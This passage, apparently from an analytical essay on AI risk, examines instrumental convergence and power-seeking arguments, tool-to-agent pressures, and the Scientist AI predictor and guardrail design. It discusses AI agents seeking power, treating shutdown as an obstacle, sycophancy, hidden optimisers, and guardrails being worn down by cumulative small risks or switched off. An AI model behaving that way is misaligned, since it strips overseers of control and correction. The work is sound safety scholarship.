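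Step 2 is the instrumental convergence claim. Bostrom's list of convergent goals also includes greater intelligence and better technology. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) points out that most of the proposed goals are forms of power, since each increases what an agent can bring about. Step 4 relies partly on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, making an agent more intelligent does not guarantee that its goals are good.

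### From useful to catastrophic

Most critics object to step 3. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many agents will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. The argument needs the third claim, which is much stronger than the other two. Thorstad observes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

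Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy their competitors, since they may care at least modestly about people elsewhere. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against picturing an agent as a single optimiser with one overriding goal. Humans have no such goal, and the paper holds that truly intelligent AI agents must be just as flexible. That claim is too strong, because a company that rewards an agent only for cutting costs pushes it towards a single goal. Modest concern for others also may not be enough to restrain an agent. If it values human control at 1 and could gain 100 by overriding it, the concern won't change its choice. Thorstad calls this rapid swamping, and accepts that agents with such values would be dangerous.

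Thorstad doubts that anyone will build agents so badly misaligned. Simple systems do go wrong. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of tomato plants that looked dry, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad expects language models to avoid such mistakes because they understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. It also explained why hoarding keys would be pointless.

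A model may make a mistake even when it can explain the mistake. In the grid experiments by Arghal and colleagues, a language model sometimes fetched a key it didn't need. This is far less serious than disempowering humanity, but it shows that a model's statements about a goal are weak evidence of what it will do.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied environments with a finite number of states, where an agent moves between states by choosing actions and a reward function gives each state a number. A policy is optimal if no other policy gets more reward. They asked what optimal policies have in common across most reward functions.

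Imagine a robot in a corridor with two doors. The left door leads to a cupboard where the robot shuts down permanently. The right door leads to a hall, from which it can enter any one of three rooms and stay there. The robot maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, so only the place where it ends up matters. Suppose the rewards for the four possible end states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have zero probability, and each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The right door is therefore the best choice three times in four:

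P(right is optimal) = 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%

With 99 rooms the figure would be 99 per cent. Shutdown is unlikely to be the best ending because it is only one of several possible endings, not because anything in this set-up gives the robot a survival instinct.

Turner and colleagues define a state's power as, roughly, the reward an optimal policy could earn from there, averaged over possible reward functions. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the cupboard has a power of 0.5. The hall has a power of 0.75, which is the average value of the highest of three draws.

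The general result holds even if the rewards aren't drawn independently. Four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the 9 in one of the rooms. Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, when one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many assignments favour the larger set as the smaller. In their Pac-Man example, a player who dies immediately is stuck in one "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

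### What the theorem leaves open

Turner and colleagues caution that this does not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The theorem is about optimal policies, and trained systems rarely have one. Some policy would lead anyone to pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that everyone therefore has the power to win. Similarly, a robot that hasn't learned to open the right door gains nothing from the three rooms behind it.

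The theorem also counts every assignment of rewards equally, whereas developers choose rewards for a purpose. A developer who wants the robot to shut down after its shift can try to choose rewards that make the cupboard the best option. The trained robot might still pursue something other than its reward, but the theorem doesn't cover that possibility because it doesn't model training.

The action that leads to more power is not always optimal. In another of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 0.75 and the other to a state with 0.67, but the first is optimal only a third of the time because it is usually a detour. The robot in the corridor also takes nothing from anyone when it chooses the hall. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they say they don't yet formally understand when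 or why this would happen.

Thorstad supports the objection to counting with a thought experiment. Suppose we replace the cupboard with Dreamland, a large network of states that the robot can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains nine of the twelve possible end states, the best end state lies there 75 per cent of the time. By the reasoning that made shutdown look unattractive, most agents should now choose Dreamland. If they would, the threat is easy to remove. If they wouldn't, because any sensible agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of end states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the original argument about shutdown is weakened too.

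This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the theorem to make forecasts. As with the thermostat's optimisation score, the result depends on which states the observer chooses to count. A defender could plausibly answer that controlling a factory is more useful than having another sheep, but that answer relies on knowing something about the agent's goals, and the theorem was supposed to work without that knowledge.

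Thorstad adds that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling his values among these actions would make him a criminal, but that doesn't mean he only narrowly avoided becoming one. The point is convincing when applied to people, because we know a good deal about how they acquire their values. Researchers know much less about how training shapes a neural network's values, so they can't dismiss the bad possibilities as confidently. But they also can't infer how likely those possibilities are from how many there are.

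### Random goals and absolute power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more choices later, though it wouldn't be certain to do any of these. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that an agent that wants to keep its options open might have reason not to disempower humans, since a world with fewer other agents to interact with may offer fewer options.

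When critics questioned how Gallow had spread probability over the possible desires, he replied that he had used the most natural method he could find and asked which one they would prefer. His question is fair, because a claim about "most goals" has no definite meaning until someone says how to count goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which uses instrumental convergence in its argument about human override, concedes that the size of the biases is an open question.

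Other philosophers dispute particular parts of step 2. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that being rational in pursuing one's goals doesn't require keeping them. If so, an agent might have no reason to resist when its developers change its goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. For example, an extra computer might slightly raise an agent's chance of success even if it is no use in the plan the agent follows, and it is unclear whether that gives the agent a reason to seize it.

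Tarsney, writing partly in reply to Gallow and Thorstad, defends a limited version of the claim that goal-directed agents tend to seek power. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He proved that if one position offers everything another does and more, an expected-utility maximiser with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the extra control extends in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival roughly fits this description, because a surviving agent can usually do nothing and get the same outcomes that its destruction would have led to.

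Gallow warned that such results can become trivial if the definition of power already implies that power is useful. Tarsney answers that the results also show that an agent may accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach the more powerful position. He responds to the objection that biases are not guarantees by noting that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

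But real choices seldom give an agent everything it had before and more. Tarsney proved that some positions can't be ranked by power without knowing more about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three become equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. An agent that is happy with any outcome except one prefers A, where it is certain to be satisfied, to B, where its chance is five-sixths. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers B, where its chance is a half, to A, where it is a third.

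The difficulty largely disappears when absolute power is within reach, because an agent that could bring about any outcome it liked could do no better in any other position. Whether it should try depends on its chance of success and on how well it would do otherwise. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to the agent, a failed attempt 0, and cooperation with people 0.6. An expected-utility maximiser would make the attempt if its chance of success was above 60 per cent. If cooperation was worth 0.95, the chance would have to be above 95 per cent. Tarsney therefore thinks we may learn little from instrumental convergence about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything close to absolute power. We can learn more from it about agents with superhuman abilities that have a good chance of getting such power.

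More power for one agent doesn't always mean less for others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, so step 5 depends on how far an agent's goals conflict with ours as well as on how much power it seeks.

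### Goals with limits

Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to object to step 2. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, a superintelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence. Once it finished the translation, it would have no use for more resources or a longer life. Drexler reads Bostrom's argument as applying only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. He thinks essentially all practical tasks have natural limits, including developing, monitoring and upgrading AI services.

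Drexler expects the convergent goals to appear in the economy as a whole. Useful software tends to survive because people keep paying for it, and competition drives companies to develop better technology. He calls these tendencies tropisms, the word for how plants bend towards light. They would exist even if no agent wanted power, and he thinks it is a mistake to treat them as the will of a single superintelligence.

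Drexler is right that intelligence alone doesn't produce these drives. Step 2 should therefore specify goals that are open-ended, or at least large enough for extra power to help. But the orthogonality thesis also allows a superintelligent system to have an unlimited goal, and Drexler describes one that people might well choose. In his example, a reinforcement-learning system has internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet that a company's shares will fall and then crash a power grid to make sure they do.

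A narrow subject doesn't guarantee a limited goal either. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that a system trying to play the best possible chess could have reason to turn every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. So a task has to limit time and resources as well as subject matter. Drexler's objection is therefore useful to a developer choosing a system's task, but less reassuring to an analyst who can't control what tasks other developers choose.

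### Goals that nobody chose

Developers who assign only limited tasks could still end up with an agent with wider goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say the root cause of worries about misalignment is "learned implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that designers didn't specify and may be unable to detect from what the system says. The paper continues an argument for non-agentic AI that Bengio and others began in 2025.

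Bengio and colleagues describe two ways in which current training might produce such agency. Language models first learn to imitate text written by people, who want to survive and get their way, so the models may pick up human drives along with knowledge. Developers then often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that its evaluators like. This favours answers for their effect on the evaluator, whether or not they are true. One result is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, which can harm vulnerable people by confirming dangerous beliefs. As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor whose training never takes the effects of its answers into account.

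On this view, safety analysis should focus on whether a system is goal-directed, whatever type of product it is. A chatbot that has learned to steer its users needs more examination than a deployed agent that only follows a fixed rule, even if the chatbot's developer never calls it an agent. An analyst who accepted this argument might therefore study a wide range of products, but would look for goal-directedness in each.

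The argument also avoids some of the objections to instrumental convergence. A model that has copied the human wish to survive doesn't have to work out that survival would help with its other goals, so Drexler's point about limited tasks and Gallow's findings about random desires don't count against it. Experiments are needed to show whether training produces such drives and how strong they are. Bengio and colleagues go further than the evidence from decision theory when they call power-seeking a near-universal consequence of goal-directed optimisation, since Tarsney's results support only a tendency that depends on the circumstances. They also set aside misuse and honest mistakes, so they argue only that agency is the root of misalignment, not of every serious harm from AI.

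### Ten times as dangerous

Even if all these doubts are reasonable, agents might deserve most of the attention because so much is at stake. Richard Ngo put this as a piece of arithmetic while defending his comments on Drexler's report. If superintelligent agents are ten times as dangerous as services, and there is more than a 10 per cent chance that people will eventually build them, then agents are the bigger threat. The comparison takes it for granted that services will exist. If the risk from services is d, then:

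risk from agents = (chance that people build them) × 10d

This is greater than d whenever the chance is above one in ten. More generally, if agents are k times as dangerous, the break-even chance is 1/k. The table below assumes a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe from services and shows how the result changes with the other two inputs. The figures are illustrations, not estimates.

| Danger of agents relative to services | Chance that people build them | Risk from agents | Risk from services |
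|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| 10 times | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 times | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 3 times | 50% | 3% | 2% |
| 1.5 times | 50% | 1.5% | 2% |

The spread of deployed agents since 2019 makes a low number in the second column harder to defend, although most products on sale today fall short of Carlsmith's conditions. The disagreement is therefore now mainly about the first column. Thorstad's and Drexler's objections are reasons to lower the ratio, while the argument from learned drives is a reason to raise it. None of these arguments includes a number, and Ngo's factor of ten was only a supposition.

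Shah accepted that Ngo's statement was literally true but had several problems with what it implied. The ranking can also change once an analyst considers, as Ngo had earlier, how much of each risk research could remove. In the row where agents carry a 10 per cent risk and services 2 per cent, removing a twentieth of the risk from agents would reduce it by 0.5 percentage points. If the same money could remove two-fifths of the risk from services, it would reduce that risk by 0.8 points. In this row, work on services is the better investment whenever the share of risk it removes is more than five times the share that work on agents removes. The shortage of research on services that Shah had mentioned could make extra work there even more valuable.

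The two risks also overlap. Someone might use advanced services to build a dangerous agent, and an analyst could record the resulting catastrophe under either heading. Better controls on services would then reduce both risks, so crediting them only with the 2 per cent would underestimate their value. Similarly, a method for detecting hidden goals might be useful for both a purchasing agent and a chatbot. An analyst with a limited budget therefore has to estimate what each piece of work would prevent, rather than just compare the totals for agents and services.

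## Can powerful AI be built and kept without goals of its own?

Safety analysis could focus on goal-directed agents and miss little if every sufficiently capable AI system became one. If some powerful systems could remain without goals of their own, analysts would also need to study the harm those systems might do, and developers could get much of the benefit of advanced AI without building something that resists correction. Whether powerful systems can remain without goals depends partly on what training can produce and partly on what people do with the result, since a few lines of code can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent, as in Veedrac's story.

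### Why tools might turn into agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will displace tools because they are both more useful and better at learning. The case for usefulness is largely about speed. Suppose a purchasing system takes nine minutes to prepare an order and a buyer takes one minute to approve it. If the system becomes 100 times as fast, it prepares the order in about five seconds, but the buyer still needs a minute. However much the AI improves, the whole process can't become more than ten times as fast unless the company removes the buyer. This follows from Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time. Gwern applies the law to high-frequency trading, where a firm whose human overseers took up half the time of each decision could at most double its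 speed by improving its algorithm.

The people in the loop may also stop contributing anything. In "advanced chess", human players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly let the program play and picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, and some were as trivial as a slip of the mouse. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain because users want results more than advice. For example, someone who asks Google Maps for a route would rather get there without driving.

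Gwern's less familiar argument, about learning, is that AI gains from choosing which examples to learn from, how long to work on a hard question and which experiment to run next. Similarly, researchers who check a medical trial's results as they come in can often stop after treating a fraction of the patients needed in a fixed-size trial, where they have to treat everyone even if one drug soon proves better. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, in principle it should never do worse than a tool.

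That last argument compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool and leaves out what each would cost to train. Gwern also counts many things as actions, including attention, a mechanism that lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others. A translation program that uses attention is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense. A system that picks its next experiment to reduce its own uncertainty is closer to an agent, but it need not have any goal beyond answering accurately. The essay makes a good case that capable AI will make many choices, but a much weaker case that it will have long-range goals.

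Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might recommend its own conversion into an agent. A good plan makes the best use of the user's resources, such as money, energy and influence. The tool is one of those resources, and it may be cleverer than anyone the user could hire. The best plan for almost any goal might therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. A plan could have the same effect without stating this openly, by arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

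One reader objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would have no reason to create an agent that never stops. Armstrong answered that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop limits the tool's actions but not the contents of its plan. Another reader expected future tools to develop gradually from earlier ones that had not turned into agents, and asked when one was supposed to become an agent. Armstrong replied that he could construct a simple case where the best plan was to turn the tool into an agent, and that the real question was how far that case applied to the real world.

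A user can always reject such a plan, and a search over plans gives the tool no reason to disguise it, as Grace's distinction between plans and sentences shows. But many users would gladly accept it. A reader of the essay asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more like an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". Commercial AI has developed in much this way over the last few years, and this can happen without the tool recommending anything.

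Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) linked agency to ability more directly in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Some people had said that language models turned out not to want very much, and asked when those who had predicted agents would change their minds. Soares replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and original engineering projects, and claimed that these were more or less the same fact. Long tasks keep going wrong in unforeseen ways, so a system that completes them has to return to its target after each setback, which is all that Soares means by wanting. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

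Soares also claimed, while admitting he gave even less argument for it, that the target need not be the one developers trained the system to pursue. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans want good food, warmth and friends, and they invented birth control. An AI that had become very good at getting around obstacles might likewise pursue a goal that was a by-product of its training, and it would then treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

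A later reviewer of Soares's essay agreed that persistence and wanting are two descriptions of the same thing, but called the point obvious and listed three reasons why a persistent system needn't cause disaster. The system might also want to act with integrity, and that could take priority whenever it conflicted with the system's other goal. Its persistence might not extend to tricking its developers. Or people might decline to build systems that finish long tasks alone.

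The goal-directedness also need not be in the model itself. The model and scaffold may persist only in combination, as with the purchasing agent that tries another supplier after a refusal. Soares is right that something has to hold on to the target during a long task, but twenty lines of readable code could do that.

### Is the pressure logical or economic?

Shah argued that coherence doesn't require an intelligent system to have goals, then considered why people might build goal-directed systems anyway. The reasons he found persuasive were mostly economic. People have goals and want help reaching them, and once an AI is much more intelligent than its user, it makes sense to leave most decisions to it. But it follows only that the person and the AI together will pursue goals. For example, a manager could decide each morning what the AI should do and let it plan no further than the evening.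 Shah didn't think this would be safe, since very strong optimisation could do a lot of damage in a day, but such an AI would be powerful without being goal-directed over the long term.

He also accepted that goal-directed systems find solutions that people would miss, as when AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a move that astonished experts. He gave less weight to the fact that humans are both intelligent and goal-directed, because humans are a single example and evolution produced them by a crude search that developers needn't copy. The reinforcement learning of the time also seemed unlikely to produce long-range goals by itself. It trained systems in short episodes, so training an AI chief executive would have required letting it run many companies from start to finish.

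Shah discussed imitation as one alternative. As a system that imitates a person becomes more capable, it should only get better at imitating, whereas a person who becomes more capable gets better at reaching their own goals. A critic answered that nobody can predict what a goal-directed person will do in a new situation without reasoning as that person would, so a good imitator might have to become goal-directed too. Shah also thought that an assistant that took its goals from a person, and was unsure what they were, would be less inclined to protect itself or gather resources for its own ends.

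Shah's search for alternatives to goal-directed AI would be pointless if intelligence logically required goals. Economic pressure to build goal-directed AI is strong, but it can change with prices, laws and the quality of the alternatives.

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak gave a reason to think that most of a powerful AI's ability can exist without goals. He compared GPT models to forklifts. A forklift would let him lift more than a strength athlete can, but that strength belongs to the driver and the machine together, and the forklift has no goals of its own. He estimated that 99.9 per cent of the computation used to train a system such as GPT-3.5 went into teaching it to predict the next piece of text. A small amount of further training then turned the predictor into a chatbot or an agent. He expected most of a model's ability to keep coming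 from prediction, because a model can't go through trillions of training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward each time.

Barak did not deny that people would build agents this way or that the agents could be dangerous. He expected many competing agents to share the same underlying predictor. He thought this made a single dominant AI less likely, but did not necessarily make the world safer. A critic replied that a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent and that competition pushes people to do it.

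The figure of 99.9 per cent dates from 2023, and the share is smaller for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. The share of computation is also a poor guide to control, because a small amount of extra training could decide what a model's intelligence is used for. Barak's argument is best read as showing that ability and goals can have different origins, which is a reason to examine the predictor and the later training separately.

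### What the spread of agents shows

The forecasts about demand have held up well. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through a user's connected accounts without waiting to be asked, as Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*. The leading companies are no longer competing to sell the kind of program Karnofsky described, which displays its best answer and leaves the rest to the user.

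Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026 through the Model Context Protocol, the shared standard for connecting agents to tools. Stein sorted them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. About half of the published tools only read data, but action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads over the period. Most action tools support work of moderate importance, such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions are growing quickly.

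Stein used downloads as a stand-in for use, and had figures for only about a fifth of the programs that supply the tools. A download shows that somebody installed a tool, but not how often an agent used it. Software development accounted for 90 per cent of downloads, so the trend may reflect programmers more than the rest of the economy.

Stein distinguishes the actions available to an agent, which depend on its tools, from its autonomy, which depends on how its owner has set it up, and from the complexity of the goals it can pursue, which depends mainly on its model and memory. The data measure only the available actions. For example, an agent with a payment tool may still need a person's approval for every payment. Stein cites a survey in which 68 per cent of those deploying agents let them take only a few steps, typically no more than ten, before a person intervened.

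Time horizons come closer to testing Soares's claim. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or increase roughly tenfold each year.

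If Soares is right, these systems must want things more, in his sense, than the models of 2023 did. Within a task, this is very plausible, because no one gets through 27 hours of skilled work without recovering from some failures. But METR sets the target, and a time horizon doesn't measure whether the model prefers any outcome once the task is over, or whether it would object if someone cancelled the task halfway through. Persistence learned on long tasks may spread into lasting aims, and experiments can look for this. The figures on adoption and ability show that people want AI that acts and that it can now act for a long time, but not that it has long-term goals.

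### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues think developers could meet this demand with a model that had no goals at all, and their predictor is the most detailed proposal for how to do it. They call the design Scientist AI because it is supposed to explain the world as a good scientific theory does, without preferring one state of the world to another.

The design first uses software to separate facts from claims in the training data, so that the predictor won't absorb the writers' aims. Direct measurements, the results of computer programs and proven theorems count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that somebody said it. For example, the data would include the statement that the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, but not the claim itself.

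The predictor then has to explain why people say what they say. Suppose a supplier advertises delivery within five days. The supplier may deliver that fast, or may just want customers. Bengio and colleagues require that training always include the truth of a claim among the possible explanations for it. Customer reviews, complaints and shipping records also provide evidence about delivery times, so the predictor should learn to distinguish "the supplier delivers in five days" from "the supplier says that it delivers in five days". A buyer can then ask whether the supplier delivers in five days and get an answer that doesn't just imitate the advertisement.

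The predictor's answer is a probability, ideally the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a statement is true given a broad set of starting assumptions and a fixed body of data. The answer can be wrong if the data are poor, but Bengio and colleagues call it honest because its likely effects have not influenced it. For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer suggests intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof, which people can read afterwards. The predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true.

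Outside science and mathematics, the data would consist almost entirely of claims, with few confirmed facts about, say, a politician's motives. The approach therefore assumes that the predictor will carry the distinction between claims and facts over from other subjects. Bengio and colleagues expect that it will, because one underlying fact often explains many claims more simply than anything else could. They propose tests, such as checking that the predictor answers consistently when someone rephrases or translates a question, but they have not yet run them.

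### Training that ignores the effects of answers

The rule that training must never take the effects of answers into account is stricter than it sounds. A company might train ten versions of a steel-price forecaster, use them all for six months and keep the most accurate one. A version whose forecasts pushed prices towards the values it predicted would have an advantage, though nobody meant to reward that. Population-based training had a similar effect in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. Under the rule, the company would have to choose between the versions using data it already had. It could add the six months of prices to the data for a later model, but only as more facts for that model to explain.

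The predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues object only to selecting a predictor for the effects of its answers. They also state this mathematically as a symmetry. If two possible futures are equally likely given the starting assumptions and the past, swapping them should not change how training treats a predictor.

In their example, a counter starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn, and the published prediction affects which way it goes. Left and right are otherwise alike, so a predictor that respects the symmetry must treat positions 3 and −3 as mirror images. If it nudges the counter right at −3, it must nudge it left at 3. A predictor trying to bring the counter to 5 would need to nudge it right at both, so the symmetry rules out that goal. But a predictor could nudge the counter back towards 0 from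 either side without breaking the symmetry. The protection therefore works only against goals that favour one of several equivalent futures, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how many real goals are like that. They admit the requirement is hard to check by observing a system's behaviour.

The rule also covers only individual training runs, but companies choose which systems to keep over many years. A firm that dropped every forecaster its customers disliked would be selecting forecasters for their effects on customers, even if each training run followed the rule.

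Some predictions change what they predict. If a forecaster announces an 80 per cent chance of a steel shortage, buyers may hoard steel and make 80 per cent the right figure. If it announces 10 per cent, nobody hoards and 10 per cent is right. Bengio and colleagues ask for an answer that would still be correct after its release, and here both figures qualify. The scaffold, rather than the predictor, chooses between them using a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the answer with the lower risk of harm.

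They treat agency in general the same way. If a product has to search the web, run experiments or place orders, the scaffold organises the work and the predictor only supplies probabilities. The whole product may then be a goal-directed agent, but its goals are in code that someone can read. This is less reassuring when the scaffold gets its plans from another AI model, which the design also allows. Reading the code won't reveal that model's goals, so safety depends on checking each plan before anyone carries it out.

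### The guardrail

The predictor itself does the checking. Before the scaffold releases an answer or takes an action, it asks the predictor how likely a specified harm is if it goes ahead and how likely the harm is if it doesn't. It compares the two using log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

log-odds(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

rise = log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld)

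The scaffold withholds the answer if the rise in the log-odds of harm reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The log-odds would rise by about 2.3, from −6.91 to −4.60, so a threshold of 1 would block the answer. The table applies the same threshold to other cases.

| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Rise in log-odds | Result |
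|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.31 | Withheld |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | Released |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 2.30 | Withheld |
| 30% | 50% | 0.85 | Released |

The rule responds to proportional changes in the odds, which suits rare catastrophes. It would stop an answer that made a one-in-a-million disaster ten times as likely. But the same threshold would allow an answer that raised the chance of harm from 30 to 50 per cent, so developers would need a lower threshold wherever the danger was already high.

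Small increases can also add up. An answer that doubles the odds of harm raises the log-odds by only 0.69 and passes. If the scaffold compares each answer only with the current risk, ten such answers in a row raise the chance of harm from 0.1 per cent to about 51 per cent without the guardrail blocking any of them. To address this, Bengio and colleagues set a second limit on the total increase over the deployment. They suggest giving the system a risk budget to divide among its answers, but leave the details to later work. They also assume that withholding an answer is safe, which may not be true if a doctor is waiting for a diagnosis.

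### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

A perfect predictor would make the guardrail as good as the data allowed, but real training produces imperfect ones. Some might underestimate harm in just the cases where it mattered. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, over the whole deployment, by more than the chosen limit. They then prove a bound on the chance that training produces one:

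chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

They define the two quantities by sorting all possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share in any band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

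The proof takes each band separately. The share of dangerous predictors in a band is at most R before training, and training multiplies it by at most C, so it is at most C × R afterwards. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C × R. In practice, nobody can calculate C or R. If C were a billion in the example above, the bound would be 1, which no probability can exceed anyway.

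Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many mistakes that fit together. In their example, the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that slowly damages 100 healthy users over 100 critical exchanges each. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 exchanges. If 1 per cent of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10 to the power of −20,000.

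Bengio and colleagues offer this only to give a sense of scale, and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the result depends heavily on that assumption, because a predictor that had learned that growing dependence on a chatbot is harmless would make the same mistake in all 10,000 exchanges. If 1 per cent of predictors had learned this, the share would be 1 per cent. They reply that such a misunderstanding would usually conflict with other things the predictor had learned, so training would tend to correct it. That is plausible, but they concede that nobody has yet established a small R for any specific harm.

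They use the ban on rewarding effects to argue that C is small, not in the proof itself. If training never rewards a predictor for what its answers bring about, then training does not directly favour dangerous predictors, and could favour them only by accident. They apply the same reasoning to the fear that a network might develop a hidden optimiser like the ones Hubinger and colleagues described. To do harm, the hidden optimiser would have to distort many safety estimates in a coordinated way, and networks with such distortions should be rare, whatever the cause.

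Researchers could try to refute this by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar accuracy. If they found many, R would not be small, but a search that found none might not have been thorough enough.

### What is missing, and would anyone keep it?

Even an ideal predictor would miss a hazard that had left no sign in the data. The safety argument for Scientist AI does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, hostile prompts, interactions among predictors, or the safety of agents built on top of them. An analyst who looked only for goals could therefore approve a Scientist AI that gave a criminal accurate advice about which company to attack.

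The design is also unfinished. Bengio and colleagues specify what the software that separates claims from facts must do, but not how to write it. They want developers to train the predictor from scratch rather than adapt an existing language model, so the first one would be expensive. They argue that the predictor could in principle learn everything a language model learns from the same data and computing power, but they have not tested this.

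In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) assessed an earlier version of the Scientist AI proposal alongside six other safety techniques. They asked which of seven general conditions could make each technique fail. Scientist AI and one other technique did best. Scientist AI's clear weakness was what they call the safety tax, the money or performance that developers give up for safety. They expected systems trained this way to be substantially less capable than ordinary language models for the foreseeable future, which would tempt companies to use something else. They also thought that agency might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, and that a superintelligent chatbot without goals could still cause a catastrophe if people misused it.

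Two of the good marks in Dung and Mai's assessment assume that the training prevents agency, which is the point in dispute. They reason that a system without agency can't pretend to be aligned and doesn't have to carry good behaviour over from training to new situations. Their worry about cost is more solid, and they suggest that publicly funded projects might accept costs that competing companies would not. Theorists studying filters in general have argued that no separate filter can reliably catch every harmful output of a more capable model.

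The design does have one commercial advantage over the tools Karnofsky had in mind, because the predictor can check an agent's work without replacing the agent. In the purchasing example, the buyer's approval took most of the 65 seconds each order needed. A predictor that checked an order in five seconds would cut the total to about ten. That would remove much, but not all, of the economic reason for dropping the check. Sooner or later the guardrail would block a profitable order, and the company could raise the threshold or switch off the guardrail. The system's safety would then depend more on who was allowed to change these settings than on how the predictor was trained.

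## Which harms does an analysis centred on agents leave out?

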